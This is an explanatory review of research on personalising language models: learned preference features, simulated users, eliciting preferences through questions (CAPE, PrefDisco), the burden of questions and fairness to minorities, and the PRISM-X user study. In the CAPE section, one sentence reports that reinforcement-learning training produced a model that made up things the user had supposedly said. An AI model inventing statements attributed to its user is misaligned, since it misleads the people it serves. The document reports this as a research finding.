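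However, each simulated user was just a combination of three either/or preferences: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. Three well-chosen yes/no questions would identify any of them. GPT-4o wrote the responses, named the features and made the users' choices, so the features probably fit these users better than they would fit real people.

Named features can help users when the questionnaire's options don't suit them well. One of the fantasy characters, an aggressive barbarian called Grog, had only fairly cautious actions to choose from. A language model rated how well his choices suited him at an average of 2.87 out of 5. After learning from those choices which features he favoured, the system generated actions that scored 3.30. So a provider can learn the direction of someone's tastes even when no available option goes far enough. It could also show users the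 weights and let them correct mistakes, which is impossible with LoRe's unlabelled functions.

### Practising on simulated people

Singh and colleagues generated over a million comparisons by simulated people, whom they tried to make both varied and consistent. If a person's description didn't determine which response they would prefer, a language model picked one at random and added a detail to the description to explain the choice. This made repeated judgements much more consistent.

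A language model trained on this data reads a new user's comparisons as part of its prompt. An extended version first writes a description of the user. With 1,500 simulated users, the basic version beat the original model 83% of the time and the extended version beat it 90% of the time. The original model won 91% of the time when it could read the user's true description. By this measure, the comparisons provided almost all the information in the description that was useful for answering.

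Although all of the training data was artificial, the personalised responses had a 68% win rate over the original model's with 50 real people. This was lower than the 83% with simulated people, as expected, because the researchers had edited the simulated people until their preferences were consistent. The real participants also preferred the personalised responses 72% of the time to those of a model trained on the same varied responses without personalisation, which makes it less likely that the training data improved the answers for everyone.

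### Why accuracy levelled off at three comparisons

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how accuracy changes over a user's first few comparisons. Its model reads the user's past comparisons, writes a description of the user and a list of scoring criteria for the current prompt, and scores the two responses. The test used the choices of 131 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models.

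| Comparisons per user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| Standard error | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

A reward model fine-tuned on everyone's preferences, with no information about the individual, was 67.2% accurate. The personalised model was less accurate than this with one or two comparisons, and more accurate only with three.

Zhang and colleagues argue that three choices are the minimum for judging whether a user is consistent, because a single choice may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern. They use three comparisons in all their other experiments. The jump from two comparisons to three is large compared with the standard errors, so the third probably helped this model.

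The evidence that a fourth comparison doesn't help is much weaker. If the errors are independent, the difference in accuracy between three and four comparisons has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so a fourth could have added several points without showing up in this test. The researchers tested no more than four, so accuracy could also rise again with 10 or 20. They trained the model separately for each number of comparisons, so the curve also reflects how well each training run went.

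The model could get more from the same three comparisons. Accuracy rose to 75.9% when it generated 16 sets of criteria for each user and averaged the resulting scores together with scores based on eight similar users. Scores based on the similar users alone gave only 66.9%, so the user's own comparisons did matter.

The number three may also be specific to these users. The Chatbot Arena data came from a benchmark whose designers had selected people whose preferences were hard to predict but suitable for personalisation. On PRISM, three comparisons gave 65.3% accuracy, only 2 points above the fine-tuned model without personal information. The simulated users of Shenfeld and colleagues still benefited from their tenth answer, and slightly from their twentieth.

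Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model worked only for common tastes. They sorted the PRISM users' preferences into groups of very different sizes. Overall accuracy was almost the same whether they weighted every group or every comparison equally, although accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%. But the groups came from the model's own descriptions of the users. If the model described an unusual taste as a common one, that user would be placed in a larger group, and this check would not reveal the error.

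## Asking five questions before a chatbot answers

A chatbot can also ask users how they want it to handle a task, instead of inferring this from their choices between finished responses. Bose and colleagues give the example of two people asking how best to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, while a patient with no medical training wants simple steps in plain language. Neither is likely to mention these preferences unless asked.

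### Letting the language model choose its questions

The simplest approach is to tell a language model to ask questions before it answers. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tried this in *PrefDisco* with 21 models on problems from ten existing tests of mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning. They used language models to invent 100 people with different personalities and expertise, and set each person's preferences separately for each problem. For example, the same person may want technical terms when studying for an exam but plain language in a medical emergency.

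A language model graded each response from 0 to 5 on how well it matched each preference, and the response's score was the weighted average of those grades. If a user gives empathy a weight of 0.7 and plain language a weight of 0.3, a response with grades of 4 and 2 scores 3.4. Every model answered under three conditions: with no information about the person, after asking up to five questions, and with the person's full preferences. The researchers calculated what share of the gap between the no-information score and the full-preferences score was closed by asking questions.

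The share was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), meaning that answers given after asking questions suited people less well than generic ones. Li and colleagues describe this as 29% of attempts, but each combination averages many conversations, so the percentage of individual conversations that went badly may be quite different. The results ranged from −50% for OpenAI's o3 on a logic test to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics.

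The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and asking more was associated with better scores. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more made the answers fit the user worse in mathematics and science and better in social reasoning.

Personalising also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems when they answered generically, 61.8% when they had the full preferences and 60.1% after asking. About two-thirds of the loss therefore came from satisfying the preferences rather than from the conversation.

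The preferences may not be realistic. A language model labeled which ones were relevant to each problem, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time. Guessing would have matched about 50% of the time, because half of the preferences in that check were relevant.

Newer models still ask too little. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed essential details from real requests to a commercial assistant. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in fewer than 11% of these cases. One reason may be that models underestimate how much they don't know. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models logic problems with two missing facts. The models guessed too low about four times as often as too high when estimating how many facts were missing.

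### Users who comment on a draft

A second benchmark suggests that finding out users' preferences is harder than satisfying them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four small language models on simulated users with up to three hidden preferences. The model could ask up to ten questions and wrote a complete response after each answer. It succeeded as soon as one response satisfied all the preferences, which makes the test lenient because the model gets up to ten chances.

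The paper's summary gives success rates from 32% to 98%, although some individual results were lower. With three preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping.

The order of the questions explains some of the differences. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini started with general questions and asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regional dishes and festivals first, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

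The researchers also tried letting users comment on a draft instead of just answering questions. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent summaries rose from 64% to 100%. But simulated users know exactly what they want, and Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt real people would often put in this much effort.

### Learning which preferences go together

Bose and colleagues don't rely on a language model to choose the questions. Their method, CAPE, is short for "Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation" (an earlier version of the paper, *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, called it PEP). It works in two stages:

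1. Before any new user arrives, CAPE learns from earlier users' complete profiles how preferences go together.
2. It asks the new user five questions, updates its prediction after each answer, and fills in the preferences it never asked about.

For each question, the user rates one criterion, such as humour, from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer), or declines to rate it if they have no strong preference. A language model then writes the response from the predicted profile.

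The update is easiest to follow if users fall into types. When a user gives answer $v$, Bayes' rule changes the probability that they belong to type $k$ to

$$P(k\mid v)=\frac{P(k)\,P(v\mid k)}{\sum_{j}P(j)\,P(v\mid j)}.$$

Suppose 60% of users are casual and 40% are formal. CAPE asks about a conversational tone, and the user answers 1. Half of formal users would give that answer, but only 5% of casual ones. The probability that this user is formal rises from 40% to

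$$\frac{0.4\times0.5}{0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.05}\approx 87\%.$$

If 70% of formal users and 10% of casual users want formal definitions, the probability that this user wants them rises from 34% to 62%, even though CAPE hasn't asked about definitions. The same inference is wrong for someone who dislikes a conversational tone but otherwise has casual tastes.

For their main results, the researchers replaced the types with linear regression, which worked better on every task set. Each criterion has its own formula that predicts the user's rating from their answers about the other 14 criteria. The formula has two inputs for each of those criteria, one for whether the user has rated it and one for the rating. CAPE has about 12,000 adjustable numbers in total.

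CAPE next asks the question with the highest information gain or the one whose answer is hardest to predict, depending on the task set.

### A casual user and a formal user

The main baseline was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning. It asked five questions, and its only feedback was the score of the final response.

The paper compares the two methods on the question "Why might someone walk to work instead of driving?" The casual user wants a conversational tone, humour and real-world examples. The formal user wants formal definitions, a structured format and comprehensive coverage. The users' ratings are in brackets, and a dash means no strong preference.

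| Question | CAPE, casual user | CAPE, formal user | Reinforcement learning, both users (casual, formal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversational tone (5) | Conversational tone (1) | Conversational tone (5, 1) |
| 2 | Humour (4) | Formal definitions (5) | Academic citations (–, –) |
| 3 | Real-world examples (5) | Structured format (4) | Technical terminology (1, 3) |
| 4 | Storytelling (3) | Comprehensive coverage (5) | Abstract principles (–, 2) |
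| 5 | Analogies (–) | Precise language (3) | Theoretical framework (–, –) |

CAPE finds all three of each user's preferences by its fourth question. The trained language model ignores the first answer and finds one of the casual user's preferences and none of the formal user's.

In another example, it asked eight people with different preferences the same first three questions about a medical case. Only one of the eight cared about any of the three topics. Over the whole experiment, different answers led CAPE to a different next question 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for reinforcement learning.

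Changing the questions isn't enough to make the answers suit users. CollabLLM, a language model trained to be generally interactive, changed its questions more often than CAPE on mathematics problems, but the questions stayed generic and its final answers suited users much less well.

### Learning to ask from the final score alone

Bose and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning works poorly because a final score doesn't show which questions helped. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that a model may learn to ask fewer questions if each one also carries a penalty.

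With $C$ criteria and $T$ questions, the number of possible sequences is

$$\frac{C!}{(C-T)!},$$

which for 20 criteria and five questions is about 1.9 million. A sixth question would multiply this by 15. If the model has to try a substantial fraction of these sequences, the data it needs grows exponentially with the number of questions.

A complete profile, by contrast, provides a separate rating for every criterion. For users who fall into $K$ types and choose among $V$ possible ratings, the number of profiles needed is of order

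$$\frac{KCV}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. This doesn't depend on how many questions the provider will later ask.

The argument assumes that the final score is the only feedback and that the model can't apply what it learns from one sequence to another. The general bounds that Bose and colleagues cite are polynomial in the number of situations a model can face. The growth becomes exponential because Bose and colleagues count every possible history of questions and answers as a separate situation. But a language model can generalise between similar histories. Asking the same questions in a different order also usually reveals the same preferences, and the 1.9 million sequences contain only 15,504 different sets of five questions.

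For five questions, the formulas don't show a large advantage either. If the constant is 1, the second formula gives 100,000 profiles, or 2 million answers, for ten types, 20 criteria, five possible ratings and an error of 0.1. Trying every sequence of five questions once would take 9.3 million answers, less than five times as many.

Reinforcement learning can also give each question its own reward. Zhang and colleagues use another language model to map out possible conversations in advance and merge those that revealed the same information. They reward each question for what it reveals immediately and for how well the conversations after it turn out. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions in response to about 88% to 91% of vague requests, up from about 2%, but only 5% of complete ones. Without the training, instructing the model to ask led it to question 43% of complete requests.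 However, the vague requests lacked facts about the task, such as a budget, rather than information about how the user likes explanations. The researchers also didn't test the same method with only a final reward.

Belief models can be combined with reinforcement learning. In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a belief model's questions in medical cases, then rewarded it according to how much each question reduced uncertainty about the answer. A second language model chose answers based on the small model's conversations. Its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 72.9% after the imitation training and to 75.6% after the rewards.

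### How much of the gap closes without questions

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of the PrefDisco task sets, with 100 problems each and 50 simulated users per problem. They used 80% of the problems for training and the rest for testing. CAPE could ask about 15 criteria for each problem, but the average user cared about only two to four of them. The simulated users answered briefly and volunteered nothing. When the researchers tried more talkative ones, reinforcement learning produced a model that made up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated users went along with them.

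GPT-4.1 wrote the final response for every method. The table shows how much of the gap each method closed between a generic response and one based on the user's true profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| CollabLLM | 20.3% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
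| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

CAPE did best on all four, but the population average, which requires no questions, came second on three of them. CAPE's five questions added only four to six percentage points to that result.

The population average probably does so well partly because of how responses are scored. The judge scores only the criteria a user cares about, and gives zero for any the response doesn't address. A response that covers all 15 criteria at their usual levels will therefore cover the two to four that count, and it loses nothing for including the others. A real user might find such a response cluttered.

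The comparison also favours CAPE over the language models because CAPE predicts a rating for every criterion, while the model told to ask and the model trained by reinforcement learning were both instructed to report only preferences the user had expressed. A provider could fill the gaps in the language models' profiles with the population's averages, but the researchers didn't test this.

Bose and colleagues report that CAPE needs 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions than reinforcement learning to reach the same score. The largest figure comes from social reasoning and common sense, where reinforcement learning scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. But on both task sets, the population average, which requires no questions, also beat reinforcement learning's five-question score, so most of CAPE's advantage there doesn't depend on asking questions.

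### Correlations matter more than the choice of question

If CAPE couldn't use correlations, each answer would improve its prediction for only one criterion. When a user cares about three of 15 criteria, five random questions cover one of them on average and miss all three 26% of the time. In tests, a version without correlations improved very slowly on the population average as it asked more questions.

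Even random questions help a method that uses correlations. After five random questions, CAPE had closed 21% of the gap between the population average and full information. Choosing the questions adaptively raised this to 24%, but so did asking a sixth random question. The population average had already closed at least 72% of the full gap, so the extra three percentage points are less than one point of the full gap. On the judge's scale, random questions scored 0.01 below the best adaptive method on every task set, which is no more than the usual variation between trials.

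The example of the casual and formal users therefore overstates how much adaptive questions mattered overall. A provider with a good model of which preferences tend to occur together could ask five random questions and get nearly the same result.

Choosing questions at random wouldn't work for every task. The belief model of Echarghaoui and colleagues reached 67.9% accuracy on medical cases when it chose the most informative questions, but only 52.1% with random ones. A diagnosis can depend on one particular symptom, and knowing what the average patient is like doesn't show whether this patient has it. Preferences about explanations overlap more, so CAPE can learn something useful from almost any answer.

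### Collecting complete profiles first

CAPE learned from about 4,000 complete profiles per task set, with 50 users for each of 80 training problems. If each profile takes 15 answers, that is 60,000 answers. Each new user then answers five questions instead of 15, saving 10 answers, so the provider has to serve 6,000 new users to save as many answers as it collected for training. The experiment used artificial profiles, so no one had to answer the questions. Bose and colleagues suggest that a real provider could collect profiles through user studies or paid annotation.

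Learning the population average requires fewer answers from each person than learning correlations between criteria. The provider can ask different people about different criteria and average the answers for each one, so nobody has to complete a long questionnaire. To learn how two criteria are correlated, it needs the same people to answer about both.

Echarghaoui and colleagues use a language model's general knowledge instead of starting from profiles. The model lists the factors that could affect the answer, then labels possible answers as likely, neutral or unlikely for each factor. The system adds new factors during the conversation if its questions aren't reducing uncertainty fast enough. The researchers tested this on diagnoses, detective cases and puzzles, which have correct answers, so it is unclear whether a language model could guess equally well which tastes go together.

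Rare preferences remain a problem even with complete profiles. The researchers excluded any criterion that fewer than three users cared about, and the published scores are averages over users. So the test doesn't show how well CAPE serves people with very unusual tastes, or whether filling in their preferences from the majority's pattern makes their results worse.

CAPE also needs a list of criteria in advance, and it can't ask about a preference the user hasn't formed yet. In the benchmark *AcCoRD* (2026), for example, a simulated shopper may want running shoes with carbon-fibre plates only after the assistant has mentioned a pair that has them. Other preferences in the benchmark are impossible to satisfy, so the assistant has to negotiate an alternative. The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

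## How many questions are worth a user's time

CAPE always asks five questions, although a provider that asked none and assumed the population's average preferences did nearly as well. Whether five is too many depends on how much each question burdens the user. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) measure that burden on the same scale as the benefit of a better answer, and work out how many questions a chatbot should ask before it produces something like a travel plan.

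### Two opposite kinds of user

In the model, a task involves $n$ yes/no preferences, and each user belongs to one of two clusters with opposite tastes. The typical member of one cluster would answer yes to everything, and the typical member of the other would answer no. Actual users differ from their cluster's typical member on each preference independently with probability $p$. For example, some visitors to a city mostly want museums and others mostly want cafés, but a museum lover may still want to visit one particular café.

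The chatbot knows $p$ and the size of each cluster, but it can't ask users which cluster they belong to. It asks about $k$ individual preferences and guesses the rest. If $B$ of the guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

$$U = n - k - B.$$

A question therefore has the same effect on utility as a wrong guess. The chatbot always gets a preference right if it has asked about it, so each question adds one unit of utility for the correct preference and subtracts one for asking. Utility is then the number of correct guesses.

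Suppose there are ten preferences, the clusters are equally common and $p$ is 0.1. If the chatbot asks nothing, half of its ten guesses are right on average, for an expected utility of 5. If it asks one question, it assumes that the user belongs to the cluster that usually gives that answer. Each remaining guess is right if the user follows their cluster on both preferences or departs from it on both, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With nine guesses left, the expected utility is 7.38.

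A second question doesn't make the guesses more accurate. If the second answer points to the same cluster as the first, the chatbot makes the same guesses. If it points to the other cluster, the two become equally likely again, so the chatbot can do no better than stick with the first answer. Only eight guesses remain, still with 82% accuracy, so utility falls to 6.56. With a third answer, the chatbot can follow the majority when the first answer was misleading, which raises accuracy to 88% but leaves only seven guesses.

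| Questions asked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ = 0.1, each question costs 1 | 5 | 7.38 | 6.56 | 6.14 |
| $p$ = 0.4, each question costs 1 | 5 | 4.68 | 4.16 | 3.71 |
| $p$ = 0.1, each question costs 0.3 | 5 | 8.08 | 7.96 | 8.24 |

With ten preferences and a penalty of 1 for asking a question, asking one question is better than asking none only if $p$ is below one third. When $p$ is 0.4, one answer raises accuracy only from 50% to 52%, so asking is worse than guessing.

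If a question is less of a burden to the user than a wrong guess, as in the last row, asking three questions is better than asking one, but a chatbot that looked only one question ahead would stop after the first. Three questions can also be best when a question is as much of a burden as a wrong guess, if there are enough preferences to predict (at least 32 when $p$ is 0.1). If the burden of a question is less than $p$ times that of a wrong guess, the chatbot should ask about every preference, because it would get at least a share $p$ of its guesses wrong even if it knew the user's cluster.

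### Small minorities

Now suppose that only 10% of users belong to one of the clusters, again with ten preferences, $p$ at 0.1 and a cost of 1. A chatbot that asks nothing gives everyone what the majority wants. Majority users get an average utility of 9 and minority users get 1, so the overall average is 8.2. If the chatbot asks one question and follows the answer, both groups get 7.38. The question raises the minority's utility more than sevenfold, but a provider that maximises average utility won't ask it, because the overall average falls.

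A provider that asks a question may still ignore the answer. An answer typical of the minority is as likely to come from a minority user who follows their cluster (10% × 90%) as from a majority user who departs from theirs (90% × 10%). The chatbot could ignore the answer and still average 7.38, but majority users would get 8.1 and minority users 0.9. If the minority were any smaller, ignoring the answer would give the higher average.

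Minority users can be served badly even if answers are perfectly reliable. If $p$ is zero, one question always reveals the user's cluster. Asking it lowers every user's score by 1 and gives each minority user $n$ correct preferences instead of none, so it raises the average score only if the minority's share is above $1/n$. With ten preferences, a provider that cares only about the average would never ask the question if the minority were 9% of users.

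*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in personalised reward models. On simulated users from PersonalLLM, three existing methods correctly predicted 87% to 89% of majority users' choices, but only 34% to 70% of minority users' choices. The lowest figure is worse than guessing, probably because that method mostly predicted that minority users would choose what the majority prefers.

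Changing how the model is trained can be an alternative to asking more questions. Zhao and colleagues first trained a specialised model for each group, then trained a single model to imitate the one for each user's group. The single model reached 75% accuracy for the minority and 91% for the majority. The developer has to know which group each user in the training data belongs to, but not which group new users belong to.

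### Giving more weight to bad results

A provider that cares about inequality can maximise a different total:

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{users}} U^{\,1-\gamma}\Big].$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly the provider dislikes inequality. At $\gamma = 0$, $W$ is the sum of everyone's utilities. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, maximising $W$ becomes the same as maximising the product of the utilities, and as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, only the lowest utility matters.

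With $\gamma = 2$, giving one user 9 and another 1 is as good as giving both 1.8. In the example with a 10% minority, suppose for simplicity that everyone gets their group's average. Asking nothing is then as good as giving everyone 5, while asking the question gives everyone 7.38, so the provider should ask it.

Greater aversion to inequality doesn't always justify more questions. With 25 preferences, equal clusters and $p$ at 0.1, one question gives the highest average utility. Park and colleagues found that the best number rose from four at an inequality aversion of $\gamma = 2$ to six at $\gamma = 5$, then fell to two at $\gamma = 10$.

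The number of questions worth asking rises at first because a chatbot that puts a user in the wrong cluster gets most of its guesses wrong. Extra questions make this mistake rarer, and a provider that dislikes very bad results will take more of every user's time to avoid them.

At very high $\gamma$, the provider's choice depends almost entirely on how often users get zero utility because every guess was wrong. Each question leaves fewer guesses, so fewer have to be wrong for this to happen. With ten preferences, a chatbot that asks nothing can guess yes for five and no for the other five. The chance that all ten are wrong is then (0.1 × 0.9)⁵, or about 6 in a million. After one question, the chance is about 12 in a million even with the safest set of guesses. The provider therefore asks nothing, even though users then get an average utility of 5, about a third less than the 7.38 they would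 get with one question.

### Ten kinds of sushi

Park and colleagues tested their predictions on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A decision tree chose which kinds to ask about, and the researchers filled in the most likely values for the rest. Each question carried a penalty of 0.3.

Average utility didn't rise until the third question, and it was highest at four questions. The best number was nine with $\gamma = 5$ and ten with $\gamma = 10$, where every user has a utility of 7. The best number didn't fall again at high $\gamma$, because users who answer every question still have positive utility when each question reduces it so little.

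The high numbers depend on how the researchers predicted the missing answers. Everyone likes exactly two of the ten kinds of sushi, so a provider that asked nothing and predicted that nobody likes any would make two mistakes per person. Everyone would get 8, which is better than asking all ten questions however much the provider dislikes inequality. The last question is never necessary, because nine answers reveal the tenth. The test still supports the prediction that the best number of questions can depend on aversion to inequality, but it doesn't show that a provider should ask about every kind of sushi.

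### Questions that pay off in later tasks

The two-cluster model counts only the benefit to the current task. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach for AI agents, which ask a question only if its expected value exceeds a fixed penalty. The paper tests this method on a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 and diagnosing a patient was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01, while the best alternative, asking exactly five questions, scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.2, the method still asked questions and scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0.

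An agent that serves the same person for months can use an answer many times. Suppose asking which seat a traveller prefers carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, but the answer makes up for the penalty after three flights. For each unknown preference, the agent in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the answer would improve its choices on sample tasks, multiplies this by the expected frequency of similar tasks, and subtracts the penalty for asking.

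The researchers tested it on 180 simulated users with 27 attributes each, such as seat preference and meal budget. The users' tasks came from 16 families, including flights, restaurants, gifts and meetings. Each task had a utility between 0 and 1, and the researchers could calculate exactly how much an answer improved it. The agent had a limited budget for questions at each task, and could also ask questions before the first task. Its net utility was its total utility over ten tasks, minus a penalty for asking questions and a smaller penalty for disclosing sensitive information.

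To check whether the agent chose its questions well, the researchers also tested four simpler rules that could ask each user no more questions than the agent had. The table marks these rules with an asterisk.

| How the agent chooses questions | Questions per user | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 6.289 |
| Asks everything | 13.5 | 4.918 |
| At random* | 3.7 | 6.234 |
| Whatever a language model considers most important* | 3.0 | 6.188 |
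| Preferences it expects to use most often* | 3.8 | 6.400 |
| Preferences with the largest effect on any one kind of task* | 3.7 | 6.683 |
| Value for the current task only | 2.0 | 6.664 |
| Value for later tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 3.7 | 6.755 |
| Full-information benchmark | 2.1 | 7.058 |

The benchmark is an agent that already knows the user's answers and future tasks but is still penalized for each question it uses. Valuing questions by their later use closed 61% of the gap between asking nothing and this benchmark, compared with 49% for valuing them by the current task. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing questions at random and letting a language model choose them were both worse than asking nothing, so a limit on questions doesn't help much if the agent asks the wrong ones.

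The advantage of looking ahead grew with the number of tasks, from about zero with one task to 0.175 with 20. Over 20 tasks, 34% of the preferences that were worth asking about and fitted the budget were like the traveller's seat, in that no single task justified asking about them. Among users who had such preferences, the agent that valued only the current task asked about 5% of these preferences, while Wang and colleagues' agent asked about 80%.

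The benchmark agent asked about only 45%, so 80% was probably too many. Over ten tasks, 39% of the questions that Wang and colleagues' agent asked were of no use, compared with 3% of the benchmark agent's. The benchmark agent also never needed to ask about these preferences before the first task that used them. So an agent can wait to ask until the traveller books a flight, as long as it also counts later flights when deciding whether to ask.

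Predicting an individual's future tasks made no measurable difference. Net utility was 6.755 with the language model's forecast and 6.760 when the researchers instead assumed that all kinds of task were equally likely. This may be because the simulated users' tasks were fairly evenly spread, while a real user might book flights every week and never buy a gift. The simulated users also answered precisely and never changed their minds. A question is less worth asking if its answer goes out of date, because the answer helps with fewer later tasks.

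### What a question really costs

In all three studies, the burden assigned to each question doesn't depend on how many the user has already answered. Dong and colleagues call this a first-order approximation, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the burden differs between people and questions. *Rating* (2011) compared four rating scales, from a single "like" button to a 100-point slider, using 12,847 ratings by 348 people. Finer scales generally took more effort. Rating times also depended on whether people liked the item, so even identical questions can take different amounts of time.

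How much users mind answering questions also seems to depend on what they get in return. In *User Effort vs. Accuracy in Rating-based Elicitation* (2012), Cremonesi, Garzotto and Turrin told 60 people they would receive personalised film recommendations, but showed all of them the same five popular films. People who had to rate ten films first were less satisfied than those who had to rate five, although the evidence was weak (p < 0.1). In a larger study, 900 people received recommendations based on their ratings. Satisfaction was about the same after 5, 10 or 20 ratings, so users may hardly mind extra questions if the results improve.

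The 900 participants found the recommendations most relevant after ten ratings and less relevant after 20. Yet in the researchers' simulations, the same algorithms kept finding more of the films people loved as the number of ratings grew. The extra effort of rating may have made people judge the films more harshly. If so, a provider can't measure the benefit of more ratings by users' judgments and then subtract the effort, because the effort has already lowered those judgments.

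Treating every question as an equal burden also overlooks users who give up, as some newcomers to MovieLens did when they had to rate 15 films. Someone who leaves loses all the benefit of the service, and the provider loses the answers it has already collected. One more question may be almost no burden for most users but a large loss for those who are about to leave.

Questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it answered. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement that person had stated. For example, the assistant might choose a smart lock that the user can install themselves, as they asked, but that arrives in two weeks when they need it within one.

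People whose assistant had asked questions were more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't been asked. They accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52% against 39%), but also more of the correct ones (76% against 61%). Part of the difference probably arose because the assistant's answers suited them better, since it had to pick options at random for people it hadn't asked.

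Among people who had answered questions, 37% pointed out the mistake when it was in a part of the answer that the questions hadn't covered, but only 23% did when it was in a part the questions had covered. A better fit therefore doesn't fully explain why people overlooked mistakes. A provider that counts only the seconds spent answering questions would treat the shorter review as time saved, even when the user has missed a mistake.

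## Testing personalised models on the people who supplied the data

Most evidence for personalised language models, including CAPE's results, comes from simulated users whose tastes the researchers defined in advance. Real people may be less consistent, and may not care whether a model has adapted to them. A more direct test is to train a model on real people's preference data and ask the same people whether they prefer it. PRISM-X did this in 2025 with 530 people who had rated language models two years earlier.

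### The original data

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each person spent about 70 minutes on a survey and several conversations with language models.

The survey asked people to rate how important it was that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. People also described in their own words how they wanted a model to behave. Nearly everyone wanted factual, well-written and helpful answers, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Opinions varied much more on whether a model should reflect the user's own values, and the average rating was 54.

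The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about the participant's values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that earlier numbers wouldn't influence later ones. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which wrote two versions of each reply for the participant to rate. The participants supplied 68,371 ratings, about 46 each.

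All the participants spoke English, and most were white and university-educated. They probably disagreed less than the world's chatbot users do.

### Training with and without personal weights

For the follow-up, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the PRISM data. They used direct preference optimisation, which changes the language model without first fitting a separate reward model. For each pair of responses, training reduces

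$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the response the person preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. $\pi$ is the new model's probability of writing a given response, and $\pi_0$ is the original model's. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × ln 4, or about 0.69. The function $\sigma$ converts this into a 67% chance that the person prefers $y^+$, and further training raises this figure.

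The pooled version ignores who supplied each pair. The personalised version places ten "soft tokens" in front of the user's message. These are lists of numbers that the model processes like words, although they don't stand for any actual words. User $i$'s tokens are

$$e_i = V w_i,$$

where $V$ contains ten sets of tokens shared by everyone, and $w_i$ contains the user's ten weights on those sets. LoRe also gives each user weights on a shared basis, but uses them to score finished responses, whereas these tokens influence what the model writes. Half of the training objective uses each person's own tokens and half uses a generic set, which the model can fall back on for strangers.

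The participants compared these two versions with the original Llama model and with a version that received information about the participant in its prompt. This information was a list of demographic facts and, for some participants, also a profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM answers and conversations.

### What people chose

Each of the 530 returning participants completed four trials. Three repeated the subjects from PRISM, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which the training data hadn't covered. After the trials, 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how a model should behave still represented their preferences.

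In each trial, the participant wrote one message, saw an answer from each of the four models and picked the best. The models had no names and appeared in random positions. The participant then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, though no money changed hands.

| Model | First choices | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
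|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted with user information | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

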